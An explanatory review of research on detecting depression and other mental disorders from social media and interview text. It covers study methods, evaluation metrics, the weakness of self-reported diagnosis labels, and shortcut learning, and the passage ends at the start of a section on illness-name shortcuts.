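# From Research Results to Clinical Use: Language-Based Models of Mental Health

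## What the models do and what a test score means

A language-based mental health model is a program that estimates a person's mental health state from what they write or say. Researchers mostly build these programs on social media posts, which are plentiful and cost little to collect. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 such studies from 2013 to 2018. Of these, 37 covered depression, 22 covered suicidality, and eight each covered schizophrenia, anxiety and eating disorders. The review cites accuracies of 80 to 90 percent for the field.

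The best reason for a tool of this kind is that many people with a mental disorder never see anyone who could assess them, or see someone only after months of illness. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *WPG-MoE* that an estimated 332 million people have depression and that treatment coverage remains limited. Most mental disorders have no reliable laboratory test. De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Predicting Depression via Social Media* that a diagnosis typically rests on what patients report, what relatives or friends have noticed and an examination of mental state. The process therefore usually can't start until the patient sees a clinician. Some of these people are already writing posts about how they feel. Owen, Lynham and colleagues, in *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, describe a study of first-year students' Facebook profiles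 from 2009 and 2010. Students whose status updates showed symptoms of depression were more than twice as likely to be at risk of it, yet they were reluctant to seek help in person. A program that could read such posts reliably might reach them before any clinic does.

### The usual study, step by step

Most studies use much the same method. The 2013 paper by De Choudhury and colleagues is a good example because it was among the first and describes each step.

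The researchers first collected labels by paying crowdworkers 90 cents each to fill in the CES-D, a 20-item questionnaire on depressive symptoms with scores from 0 to 60. They also asked whether respondents would share their Twitter names, and 637 of 1,583 agreed. After the researchers discarded careless answers and narrowed the group by reported date of onset, 476 people remained. Using a threshold score of 22, they classified 171 as depressed and 305 as controls, the comparison group without the condition.

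The team then reduced the text, about 2.2 million tweets, to 188 numbers per person, called features. Some features counted words, such as negative emotion words, first-person pronouns and names of antidepressants. Others described behaviour, such as how often a person replied to others, or how much they posted between nine in the evening and six in the morning, which the team called an insomnia index. The depressed users posted 38 percent less than the controls and used the first-person pronoun 68 percent more.

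The team then gave the numbers and the labels to a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds the boundary that best separates two groups of points. They tested it with ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the people into ten parts, trained the model on nine, predicted the labels of the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. The model was about 70 percent accurate, while a program that called everybody "not depressed" would have been 64 percent accurate.

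Later studies mostly follow the same method with different labels, controls and models. The label may come from a questionnaire, a person's public statement of a diagnosis, membership of a support forum, or a human reader's judgement. The controls are often random users of the same platform. A neural network or language model can process the text directly, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which words to count.

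### From word counts to large language models

Questionnaires limit a study to people willing to fill them in. Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman (2014), in *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter*, avoided this by searching for tweets of the form "I was diagnosed with X" and having a person remove the jokes and quotations. This gave them 441 users with a stated diagnosis of depression and 5,728 random controls, at very little cost. Their strongest features came from simple language models, which estimate how probable a sequence of words or characters is. They trained one model on the tweets of diagnosed users and another on those of controls, then checked which assigned a higher probability to a new tweet.

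By 2017 another team had used this low-effort labelling method at scale, collecting data from 9,210 Reddit users with a self-stated depression diagnosis and 107,274 controls. Owen and colleagues list the collection among the field's main datasets.

Shared tasks, in which many teams work on the same data and an organiser marks the results, made the scores comparable. In the *CLPsych 2015 Shared Task* (Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues, 2015), teams received 1,146 labelled Twitter users to learn from and 600 unlabelled ones to classify. The organisers removed the tweets in which users had announced their diagnoses, so that programs could not simply search for them. The eRisk lab, a yearly competition that started in 2017, added time pressure. Its programs receive a user's posts in order and must decide when they have read enough to raise an alert. The 2025 edition had 102 depressed Reddit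 users and 807 controls, and the best entry raised its correct alerts after a median of eight writings (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*). That edition also piloted a task in which teams interviewed twelve simulated people run by ChatGPT and estimated how depressed each was. This kind of conversation is the first task listed in eRisk's *Call for Participation* for 2026.

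Large language models have changed the work in two ways. First, they can do it without training on labelled examples. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, Gulino and Petrucci (2026) asked an off-the-shelf model to mark depression-related emotions in posts and found it only somewhat worse than a model trained for that purpose. Second, they have moved attention from a single yes-or-no label to symptoms. In *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, Manduru and Domeniconi (2026) had a model infer answers to the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-item questionnaire, from Reddit histories. Much of their effort went into making sure that a passage was about its author. In one case, their extraction step mistook a mental health clinic worker's remark about violent children for a sign of the worker's own agitation. They also leave an item blank when a user has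 never written about it, because someone who doesn't mention sleep may still sleep badly.

According to *PAT* (2026), models that classify a whole user now typically work in two stages. They first find the posts that resemble descriptions of symptoms, then combine those posts into a single classification. Li and colleagues built a model of this type. It compares each post with templates for the nine symptoms of the PHQ-9 questionnaire, keeps roughly an eighth of the posts, and passes them through a small language model. Five sub-networks then weigh different patterns of evidence, such as an open mention of a diagnosis, symptoms that persist over time, or a few intense posts in an otherwise ordinary history.

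### Reading the scores

On a Chinese dataset of 23,237 users, Li and colleagues report an AUC of 0.949, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and an F1 of 0.749 for the same model and test users. A reader would think the problem nearly solved from the AUC alone, but not from the F1.

An invented example shows what each number counts. Take 100 users, 20 of whom have depression, and a model that flags 24 of them.

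| | Has depression | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Model does not flag | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. Computer scientists call this recall. Specificity is the share of people without the illness the model does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90 percent. Accuracy is the share of all people the model classifies correctly, here 88 percent, but a model that never flagged anyone would be 80 percent accurate.

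F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged people who have the condition (doctors call it positive predictive value). Precision here is 16 of 24, or 0.67. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.73. The point of combining the two is that either one alone is easy to inflate. Several entries in eRisk 2025 had a perfect recall of 1.00 with a precision of 0.11, which is what you get by raising an alert on every user in the collection. Their F1 was 0.20, while the winning entry had 0.85.

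F1 also depends on the proportion of depressed users in the test set. If sensitivity stays at 80 percent and specificity at 90 percent, but the test set has 50 depressed users and 50 controls, F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.84 even though the model is the same. This matters because some datasets, including the one for CLPsych 2015, contain equal numbers of depressed users and controls.

Most models give each person a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a person is flagged. A lower threshold catches more ill people but raises more false alarms. In the 2014 Twitter study, Coppersmith and colleagues' model caught 48 percent of the users with a depression diagnosis when 10 percent of controls were falsely flagged, and 68 percent when 20 percent were. (These figures are labeled precision in the paper's caption, but by the usual definition they are sensitivities.) AUC summarizes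 performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model gives a random case a higher score than a random non-case. The 100 users above form 1,600 pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed person, so an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the model ranks 1,440 of those pairs correctly.

The two numbers in Li and colleagues' results are consistent. The model ranks a depressed user above a control about 95 times in 100. At a set threshold, it finds about 80 percent of the depressed users, and if the F1 score refers to the depressed group, as is usual, about three in ten of the users it flags are controls. A clinic would need to know the model's performance at a threshold, but Chancellor and De Choudhury found that papers very rarely reported sensitivity, specificity or predictive values.

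### Testing at home and testing elsewhere

To interpret any score mentioned so far, readers also need to know where the test users came from. Internal validation means testing a model on held-out data from the same source as its training data, for example through cross-validation or by setting aside a fixed portion of users, as Li and colleagues did with a tenth of theirs. Of the 75 studies in Chancellor and De Choudhury's review, 54 used cross-validation and 20 used a held-out set, with some using both. A shared task with hidden labels is stricter because teams cannot tune their programs to the answers, but in CLPsych 2015 the training and test users still came from the same collection.

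External validation means testing the finished model on people from another source, such as a clinic's patients. Li and colleagues partly did this when they applied their model, trained on the Chinese data, unchanged to an English-language Twitter dataset. The AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.827. Both datasets consist of social media users, so the drop gives some indication of how a change of language and platform affects the model, but not of how it would perform on patients.

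### Five uses that need different evidence

How much this matters depends on what the model is for, and "use in mental health" covers at least five tasks.

Of the possible uses, population statistics require the least accuracy about individuals. A health ministry tracking whether depression is rising can tolerate many misclassified people if the total is right. In *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations*, De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz (2013) proposed Twitter as a complement to surveys for this purpose, and Gulino and Petrucci ran their model over 469,692 Reddit comments to compare the risk profiles of four communities. Evidence for this use should show that the estimate rises and falls with a trusted survey, and continues to as the platform's membership changes.

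Screening looks for illness among people who have not sought help. In 2013 De Choudhury and colleagues imagined an application that would give its users a depression risk score and, if the score passed a threshold, warn them and tell them about professional help. Because every error affects someone, a screening tool needs known error rates in the general population, and assessment and treatment must be available for the people it flags.

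A diagnostic aid helps a clinician work out which disorder explains a patient's complaint. Training a model to separate depressed users from random ones does little to prepare it for this. One CLPsych 2015 exercise came closer, as it involved distinguishing users with depression from users with post-traumatic stress disorder, but the standard study includes no such comparison.

Monitoring is meant to detect whether a patient who already has a diagnosis is getting worse. This requires comparing patients with their own past, so a model's good score at telling one person from another is only weak evidence that it can monitor them. *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of this problem. It combines votes from three language models to identify the dominant state of mind in each post, and a further step predicts the moments of change in a user's timeline.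 To trust such a system with patients, one would want repeated clinical assessments of the same people, taken over the same months as the posts.

Crisis triage ranks people by urgency so that a limited number of responders can reach those in most danger first. Chancellor and De Choudhury mention that Facebook has used such methods in its suicide prevention work, and a challenge from IEEE BigData (2026) asks teams to grade suicide risk from posts and show the reasoning behind each grade. A missed case can end in a death, and too many alerts can cause responders to overlook real emergencies. The test therefore has to cover what happens within hours or days, with the staff who would respond to the alerts.

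### From a good score to use in care

Many of the 75 papers in Chancellor and De Choudhury's review name clinical goals in their introductions, such as better intake assessments and guidance for interventions. Researchers who survey the field are more careful. Owen and colleagues conclude that even methods that add voice, images and video to text need further development before health services could consider them. A good test score supports the conclusion that clinicians can use a model in care only with six premises, but it is easy to draw that conclusion without noticing them. How demanding each premise is depends on which of the five uses somebody has in mind. A stronger language model may well raise the score, but most of the premises would still need support.

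1. The labels are right: the people whom the dataset counts as ill have the disorder, and the controls do not.
2. The model detects illness, and does not rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset without being a sign of the disorder.
3. The people in the study resemble the patients on whom a clinician would use the model.
4. The error rates are acceptable at real prevalence, meaning at the share of ill people among those the model would actually assess.
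5. Acting on the model's output helps people, compared with doing without it.
6. The law permits the use.

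## Whether a self-reported diagnosis can stand in for a clinical one

The first premise is that the labels in a dataset of depressed users and controls are right, meaning that a clinician who had examined each person in the months when they were posting would have reached the same conclusion. Hardly any social media dataset contains such an examination, so researchers label people by an online behaviour that serves as a proxy for diagnosis. Whether the proxy can replace a clinical diagnosis depends on how often the two disagree, and for which people.

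### Five kinds of label, from weak to strong

The weakest kind of label records contact with a support community, such as following an account about depression or posting in a forum about it. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) describes a Reddit dataset of this type, with 6,805 members of the depression forum as the ill group and 57,155 users of AskReddit, a general question forum, as controls. Some people join a depression forum because they are ill, but others join because they have an ill partner, want to help strangers, or feel low after a bad month. *MATCHA* (2026), a Chinese dataset covering seven disorders, draws its users from similar topic communities but applies a further test, because taking part in one doesn't imply a diagnosis.

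A self-reported diagnosis is a person's public statement that they have received a diagnosis. It is stronger as evidence because a clinician supposedly made that diagnosis. It is also the most common label. Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media*, found 59 new English-language datasets from 2019 to 2024. Twenty used self-reported diagnoses, 18 used human annotators who read the posts, and six used questionnaires.

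A stated diagnosis is stronger evidence when clinicians or psychologists have checked it against the rest of what the person wrote. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *CNSocialDepress*, took a similar approach with 233 users of SWDD, the Chinese dataset on which Li and colleagues' model reached an AUC of 0.949. Of these users, 116 had stated a diagnosis. Four researchers with expertise in psychology read the posts without seeing the original labels, and disagreed with them for some users. They also marked 1,183 depression-related passages in the posts of the non-depressed group, against 9,123 in the depressed group, so even an expert can't tell from the presence of such passages alone whether someone is depressed. An expert reader can discount a joke or notice that the diagnosis belonged to the writer's sister, but has to judge from the text without questioning the writer.

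Everybody who fills in a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 answers the same questions, including people who never mention their health online. But few people agree to fill one in, as Bucur and colleagues note, so the samples are small.

The strongest label comes from a clinical interview. In the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM Disorders (SCID), a trained interviewer works through the official diagnostic criteria and can ask follow-up questions when an answer is unclear. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) calls such interviews the gold standard and a well-tested questionnaire the alternative. Interviews are slow, and clinicians are scarce. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026) adds that an appointment misses whatever happens between visits.

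Labels based on forum membership, a stated diagnosis or an expert's reading of posts all come from the same online activity that the model will analyse. Questionnaires and interviews are independent of that activity, and this independence matters at least as much as their accuracy.

### How phrase matching builds a dataset

Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017), in *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, built a collection of 9,210 Reddit users who reported a depression diagnosis, which many later papers rely on. They searched posts from January 2006 to October 2016 for phrases such as "I was just diagnosed with depression" and dropped anyone with fewer than 100 earlier posts. Three laypeople judged whether the author of each matching post was claiming a diagnosis, and a user stayed in the collection if at least two of them said yes.

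The team then chose controls from users who had never posted in a mental health forum or used a term related to depression or mental health. For each diagnosed user, they picked 12 who posted about equally often and in a similar mix of forums. Finally, to remove posts that gave away the diagnosis, they deleted the diagnosed users' posts in mental health forums and any of their posts containing a depression term, as the CLPsych organisers had done with announcements of a diagnosis.

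In *SMHD*, Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) extended the method to nine conditions and stopped having people read every match. Their program looks for a diagnosis phrase within 40 characters of a condition's name, including slang and common misspellings. This gave them 20,406 diagnosed users and 335,952 controls. They checked 100 matches for each condition by hand, and on average 95.8 percent were correct. Anxiety was lowest at 90 percent. Most errors came from sentences such as "My doctor diagnosed me with depression, and I also have an anxiety problem", which the program counted as a diagnosis of anxiety. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021) reports a similar error rate for bipolar disorder, with three wrong matches among 100 users.

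A language model can now do the matching. *MATCHA* used one to find posts that mention a diagnosis, prescription medication, treatment or a hospital stay, or in which the user or their family declares the disorder. Human auditors checked 200 posts, and on those where they all agreed, the model's precision was again 95.8 percent.

These figures measure only how often a program correctly identifies that somebody *claimed* a diagnosis or left similar evidence. Nobody in these checks examined a patient. The researchers are usually open about this. *MATCHA* states that its audit measures agreement with its own criterion, not clinical accuracy, and Yates and colleagues write that there is no way to verify whether their users are truthful. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) treats disclosure as an action on social media and does not use it to predict clinical status. But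 other researchers tend to drop this caution when they reuse the data. For example, *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders* (2026) takes its users from the collection that Cohan and colleagues made by phrase matching and calls them the "Clinical Group".

### Mistakes among self-reporters and controls

Jokes and quotations are the easiest errors to fix. The readers Yates and colleagues employed mostly rejected hypotheticals ("if I was diagnosed with depression"), negations, and quotations, such as a brother's announcement of his own diagnosis. A careful human reader catches nearly all of these, and a current language model probably would too.

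People who diagnose themselves might also write "diagnosed", perhaps after taking an online test or because a friend who studies psychology seemed sure. To limit this in their 2018 data, the organisers of eRisk, a yearly competition, accepted "I was diagnosed with depression" but not "I am depressed" or "I have depression", according to *A Psychologically Informed Part-of-Speech Analysis of Depression in Social Media* (2021). The rule removes the vaguer claims, but wording can't establish that a clinician was involved. People can also be mistaken about what a doctor told them, or the doctor may have been wrong. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* cites two studies in which people's reports of a past depression diagnosis agreed only modestly with diagnostic interviews. Those people were answering researchers, so joking tweets can't explain the mismatch.

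A self-reported diagnosis can be true but incomplete. More than a quarter of the diagnosed users in Cohan and colleagues' dataset reported at least two conditions, and others presumably had a second one but mentioned only the first. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its comparison between users with ADHD and users with autism, since someone in either group may have both. This is a serious problem for a diagnostic aid, which has to tell disorders apart, but it matters less for a screening tool that only has to detect that a person is unwell.

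The control groups also contain errors, because not mentioning depression is weak evidence of not having it. The eRisk 2018 controls included people who were active in the depression forum, as long as they had never mentioned a diagnosis. Yates and colleagues avoided this by excluding anybody who had ever used a mental health term. That rule probably removes many hidden cases, but it also removes healthy people who talk about mental health, so the groups differ in their willingness to discuss the subject as well as in illness. Cohan and colleagues noticed this difference in almost every forum, including the one on politics, with diagnosed users more likely than controls to use words such as "depressed".

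Phrase matching also misses people who did disclose. Li and colleagues found this in SWDD, a dataset of 3,711 depressed users and 19,526 controls. Each depressed user has a flag for whether they had reported their own depression, which was "yes" for 1,434 users and "no" for 2,277. The team screened for mismatches between flags and posts, then reviewed the candidates one user at a time. They changed 399 (17.5 percent) of the "no" flags to "yes". One of these users had written about a diagnosis two days earlier. The team changed only 16 flags from "yes" to "no", but they checked only users whose remaining posts contained no word about depression, anxiety, medication or treatment, so 16 is probably an undercount.

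This audit covered only users already labeled depressed in SWDD and moved nobody between the depressed and control groups, so it can't tell us how many SWDD users have depression. It found errors in about one in nine flags in this widely used dataset, although the flags can be checked just by reading the posts. Of the 3,711 users labeled depressed, 1,894 had not clearly stated a diagnosis of their own, so the label for about half the group must rest on weaker evidence than a disclosed diagnosis.

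### How long a disclosed diagnosis stays valid

Depression often comes in episodes. A person who announced a diagnosis in 2013 may have been well for most of 2014, yet a typical dataset gives all their posts the same label. *Then and Now* (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022) tested how much this matters by revisiting the users from the CLPsych 2015 shared task. The researchers managed to collect newer tweets for 444 users from the depression group and 172 controls, and divided the tweets into three periods: 2012 to 2015, 2015 to 2018, and 2018 to 2021.

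For a sample of 300 users, an annotator read up to 30 tweets per period and judged whether they contained evidence of depression, using the nine criteria in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. To keep the task manageable, the researchers chose the tweets that had most raised a trained model's estimated likelihood that the user was depressed.

| Period | Depression group: at least some evidence | Controls: at least some evidence |
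|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 164 of 215 (76%) | 15 of 83 (18%) |
| 2015–2018 | 49 of 107 (46%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| 2018–2021 | 31 of 79 (39%) | 5 of 40 (13%) |

About three quarters of the disclosures had visible support around the time people made them, which counts in the method's favour. Within a few years the share had fallen below half. About 4 percent of the controls showed strong evidence of depression in the first period.

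These percentages are not rates of illness. One doctoral student in computer science did all the main coding, and agreement with two other annotators was only fair to moderate (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). People who stop tweeting about depression may still have it, and 30 tweets are a small sample of three years. But even if the true decline is half as steep, a researcher who pairs an old disclosure with new posts would still train the model partly on people who have recovered. Harrigian and Dredze recommend recording the date of each diagnosis, which takes little effort because many people mention the date.

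Harrigian and Dredze also found that the models separated the two groups almost as well in the later periods (AUC 0.66, then 0.68) as in the first (0.71). This is odd, because the groups should have become much harder to separate if many of the labels had gone out of date. One explanation is that the annotator missed a good deal of depression. The researchers were more worried that the models were partly detecting traits of people who disclose a diagnosis, such as a readiness to discuss sex, drugs and family conflict in public. Those traits remain after the depression has lifted.

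### One group of people, labelled in two ways

Researchers need data on both illness and talk about illness from the same people to separate the two. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues, 2022) uses such data. The team recruited 1,450 people, nearly all through an online work platform that paid them €2.50 each, and kept the 1,006 who passed an attention check and had enough tweets in English. Each participant filled in nine questionnaires, including the Zung scale for depression, and let the team download their tweets and likes.

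The researchers ran participants' tweets from the 12 months before the survey through LIWC, a dictionary program that counts words in about 90 categories, such as negative emotions or first-person pronouns. They trained a model to predict depression scores on 70 percent of the participants and tested it on the other 30 percent. The model explained 2.5 percent of the variance in scores. A comparison model given age, gender and scrambled text explained 3.9 percent. A model given age, gender and the real text explained 4.5 percent, so a year of tweets added very little to the prediction from age and gender.

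Kelley and colleagues then compared two ways of dividing the participants into depressed and not depressed. One used the questionnaire's cut-off. The other counted anyone who had tweeted a word beginning with "depress" at least once as depressed, which came to 44 percent of the participants. Before training the keyword model, they removed every day on which a user had posted such a word.

| | Cases defined by questionnaire | Cases defined by keyword |
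|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy | 57% | 84% |
| Sensitivity | 52% | 77% |
| Specificity | 63% | 89% |

The people came from the same pool, and so did the word counts. What changed was the definition of a case, and that was enough to move the result from slightly better than chance to something that would look respectable in most papers. Only half of the participants who had used the keyword met the questionnaire's cut-off for depression. Deleting the telltale posts did not solve the problem, because people who mention depression also write differently on other days. (They may also simply write more. Somebody who tweets a lot has more chances to use the word once, and word count was among the features.)

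There are limits to how far this finding generalizes. A single use of "depressed" is a much weaker label than "I was diagnosed with depression", so the gap between 0.57 and 0.83 can't be used to estimate how inflated the results from disclosure datasets are. The participants also had fewer posts than those in some earlier studies. The model did somewhat better on people with more text, but it explained only 4.3 percent of the variance even in the quarter with the most data. LIWC also counts words without regard to context, so the experiment is worth repeating with a current language model, which might well extract more from the same tweets. This limitation doesn't explain the gap between the two labels, though, since the word counts were equally crude for both.

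The study is unusual because it included eight other questionnaires, which let the team test whether a depression model detects depression in particular. The team applied the model, without retraining, to the scores on those questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | Variance explained by the depression model |
|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety | 4.1% |
| Schizotypy (traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia) | 3.5% |
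| Depression | 2.5% |
| Social anxiety | 2.5% |
| Eating disorder symptoms | 1.1% |
| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms | 1.1% |
| Apathy | 0.8% |
| Alcohol abuse | none |
| Impulsivity | none |

The model predicted generalised anxiety and schizotypy better than depression, the condition it was trained on. The test set had only about 300 people, so the exact order may not be reliable, but nothing in the table suggests a signal specific to depression. Kelley and colleagues found the same for individual features. Heavy use of "I" and "me", which many papers treat as a mark of depression, appeared more consistently in their models of generalised anxiety, eating disorders and schizotypy than in their model of depression.

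Part of the reason is that patients often have more than one of these conditions. Kelley and colleagues cite a finding that people with major depression are about eight times as likely as others to have generalised anxiety as well. A model can't separate conditions that mostly occur together. Still, a standard dataset of depressed users and controls would never have revealed the problem, because it labels users only as depressed or not.

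### What label errors do to a test score

Wrong labels distort a result. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people who reported a depression diagnosis and 1,000 controls. Of the self-reporters, 850 have depression now, while the other 150 have recovered, misunderstood their doctor or made up the diagnosis. Of the controls, 80 have depression but never said so.

| | Has depression | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
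| Self-reporters | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Controls | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Total | 930 | 1,070 | 2,000 |

The first of two hypothetical models detects depression perfectly, flagging all 930 people who have it and nobody else. The researchers don't know who is ill, so they compare its output with the labels. The model has flagged 850 of the 1,000 people labeled as cases, so its sensitivity appears to be 85 percent. It has left 920 of the 1,000 people labeled as controls unflagged, so its specificity appears to be 92 percent.

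The second model detects people who tend to disclose things, whether or not they are depressed. It flags all 1,000 self-reporters and none of the controls, so it scores 100 percent on both sensitivity and specificity. Its real sensitivity is 91 percent (850 of 930), and its real specificity is 86 percent (920 of 1,070). Anyone choosing between the two models by their test scores would therefore choose the second, even though it is the worse model.

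In this example, the perfect detector agrees with 1,770 of the 2,000 labels, so its apparent accuracy is 88.5 percent. A model that scores higher, say 95 percent, must be reproducing some of the labelling mistakes.

Given enough examples, a model can often learn the right pattern from training data with some wrong labels. Wrong labels in the test data are a more serious problem when they come from self-reported diagnoses. People end up in the wrong group because of how they talk about themselves, which is also what the model measures, so the model can predict some of the errors and the test will count those predictions as correct. If the errors were unrelated to what people write, no model could predict them, and they would only make good models look worse than they are.

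The invented figure of 8 percent of controls is close to the 7 percent of American adults who had a major depressive episode in 2014, according to figures cited by Yates and colleagues. A dataset with careful exclusions would have fewer depressed controls. The figure of 850 may be too high. In Harrigian and Dredze's study, 46 percent of disclosers still showed evidence of depression after about three years. If the same share were still ill, a perfect detector run on those later tweets would appear to miss more than half of all cases.

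### The clinical standard is imperfect too

Researchers who work with proxy labels can fairly reply that psychiatric diagnosis isn't very reliable either. The best-known evidence is *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013), which compared the diagnoses of two clinicians who interviewed the same patient separately. For major depressive disorder, their agreement was a kappa of 0.28.

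Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. If they diagnosed at random, they would agree on 58 patients on average, with 9 diagnosed by both and 49 by neither. A kappa of about 0.28 means they agree on about 70 patients, with 15 diagnosed by both and 55 by neither. So when one clinician diagnoses depression, the other does too only about half the time.

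Questionnaires also misclassify people. Levis, Benedetti and Thombs (2019), in *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression*, pooled data from studies that had given people both the PHQ-9 and a diagnostic interview. At the usual cut-off of 10 points, the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity of 88 percent and a specificity of 85 percent compared with semi-structured interviews. Among 1,000 volunteers of whom 200 have major depression, it would correctly identify 176 and wrongly include 120 others, so about four in ten people in the "depressed" group would not have the condition.

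Nobody should expect a model to agree with a clinician's diagnosis more often than a second clinician would, so a model with an AUC of 0.80 against one doctor's opinion may be better than it looks. But researchers who use questionnaire labels can't claim to detect a disorder when they have only predicted a symptom score.

Disagreement between clinicians in the field trials only partly excuses the use of self-reported diagnoses. Those clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way, without a fixed script such as the SCID's, which exists partly to reduce this kind of disagreement. Self-reported diagnoses also carry over clinicians' errors, because a true report repeats a diagnosis that some clinician made, with the unreliability of an ordinary appointment. Self-reporting then adds errors of memory, honesty and timing, and misses people who don't disclose a diagnosis.

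Noise in the self-report labels also cannot explain the result of Kelley and colleagues. Among the same 1,000 volunteers, a perfect detector of major depression would flag 176 of the 296 people above the PHQ-9 cut-off and only 24 of the 704 below it. Its AUC against the PHQ-9 labels would be about 0.78. The Zung scale may be somewhat less accurate than the PHQ-9, but errors of this size would not lower a good model's AUC to 0.57.

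Most important, mistakes in disclosure labels depend on whether a person posts about mental health, so a model can learn them and be scored as correct for repeating them. Two clinicians disagree because a patient's symptoms are near the borderline, or because one of them asked a question that the other didn't, and there is little reason to think that these disagreements depend on whether the patient posts about mental health. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* notes that models trained on common proxies did poorly when Ernala and colleagues (2019) tried them on diagnosed patients.

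Researchers can still train models on the large disclosure datasets. Kelley and colleagues' keyword users had higher depression scores on average, so even a crude proxy carries some information, and interviewing 20,000 people for a training set isn't feasible. But researchers can test the models on more reliable labels. Testing on a few hundred people who completed an interview, or at least a validated questionnaire, in the same weeks as their posts would give a much better idea of what a model has learned than testing on another 100,000 users sorted by phrase.

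## How a model can score well without detecting illness

A dataset with excellent labels can still produce a misleading score. Clinicians used the DSM-5 criteria to diagnose the 64 depressed participants in ANDROIDS, a collection of recorded interviews in Italian. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on only the interviewer's words from these interviews. It separated depressed people from controls almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98. The same type of model scored 0.79 when given only the participants' words. A model given none of the patient's words can't be finding signs of depression in the patient's language, so the second premise, that the model detects illness, needs separate evidence.

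Even if every label is right, a model can score well without detecting illness because of shortcuts or data leakage. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, cites the usual definition of shortcut learning as reliance on rules that succeed on the benchmark and fail when conditions change. Data leakage means training on information that would not be available when the model is in use. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) lists its common forms, including overlap between training and test data and the use of facts that arise only after the outcome.

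Suppose a dataset labels a woman as depressed. If she was never ill, the label is wrong. If she is ill but the model flags her because she names her antidepressant, the model is using a shortcut. If it flags her because it saw her other posts about the same cat during training, the problem is leakage. Leakage makes the score overstate how well the model would do even on new users of the same forum. A score that depends on a shortcut may accurately predict performance on that forum, but it is no longer evidence that the model detects illness.

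### What the interviewer gives away

In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) had already found the interviewer problem in the English-language dataset of that name, which contains 189 interviews. Its labels come from the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts. A hidden person controlled the interviewer, an animated character called Ellie, by choosing from 191 fixed prompts. The researchers trained models on 107 interviews and evaluated them on 35, including 12 with depressed people.

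Their better model had an F1 of 0.85 with the participants' words and 0.88 with Ellie's. These scores correspond to 30 and 31 correct classifications out of 35, a difference of one person. More importantly, the model identified 11 of the 12 depressed people without seeing any of the participants' answers. When the researchers deliberately exploited the bias by flagging only people whom both versions flagged, they reached an F1 of 0.90, the highest anyone had reported on this dataset using text alone.

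The signal came from the second half of the interviews. A model trained on Ellie's prompts from the first half scored 0.60, while one trained on her prompts from the second half scored 0.84, the same as a model trained on all of them. In the second half, Ellie asks about past mental health problems. She may ask many participants whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression, but a "yes" leads to further questions, such as how long ago they were diagnosed and whether they still go to therapy. The model could therefore infer the participant's answer from what the operator asked next.

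Watawana and colleagues repeated the comparison on three datasets. E-DAIC is an extension of DAIC-WOZ in which Ellie runs automatically. The table shows F1 for one of their two types of model.

| Dataset | Interviewer's words only | Participant's words only |
|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | 0.53 | 0.68 |
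| E-DAIC, development set | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| E-DAIC, test set | 0.56 | 0.40 |

On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the interviewer-only model lost most of its predictive power, although those interviews came from the same project. On E-DAIC, the participant-only model's performance collapsed instead. Each of these sets has only 35 to 56 people, so the scores are noisy and any single one is weak evidence. The ANDROIDS result is harder to dismiss, but the interviewer's questions may not be its only cause. The team used speech recognition to transcribe ANDROIDS and E-DAIC, and one E-DAIC excerpt has the interviewer saying "Thanks for watching!", the kind of phrase such software produces during silence. Some of the signal attributed to the interviewer may therefore come from pauses.

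### Talk about the disorder

On social media, the most obvious shortcut is the name of the illness. If every depressed user in a dataset has written "my depression" and no control has, a program that searches for the phrase gets a perfect score.

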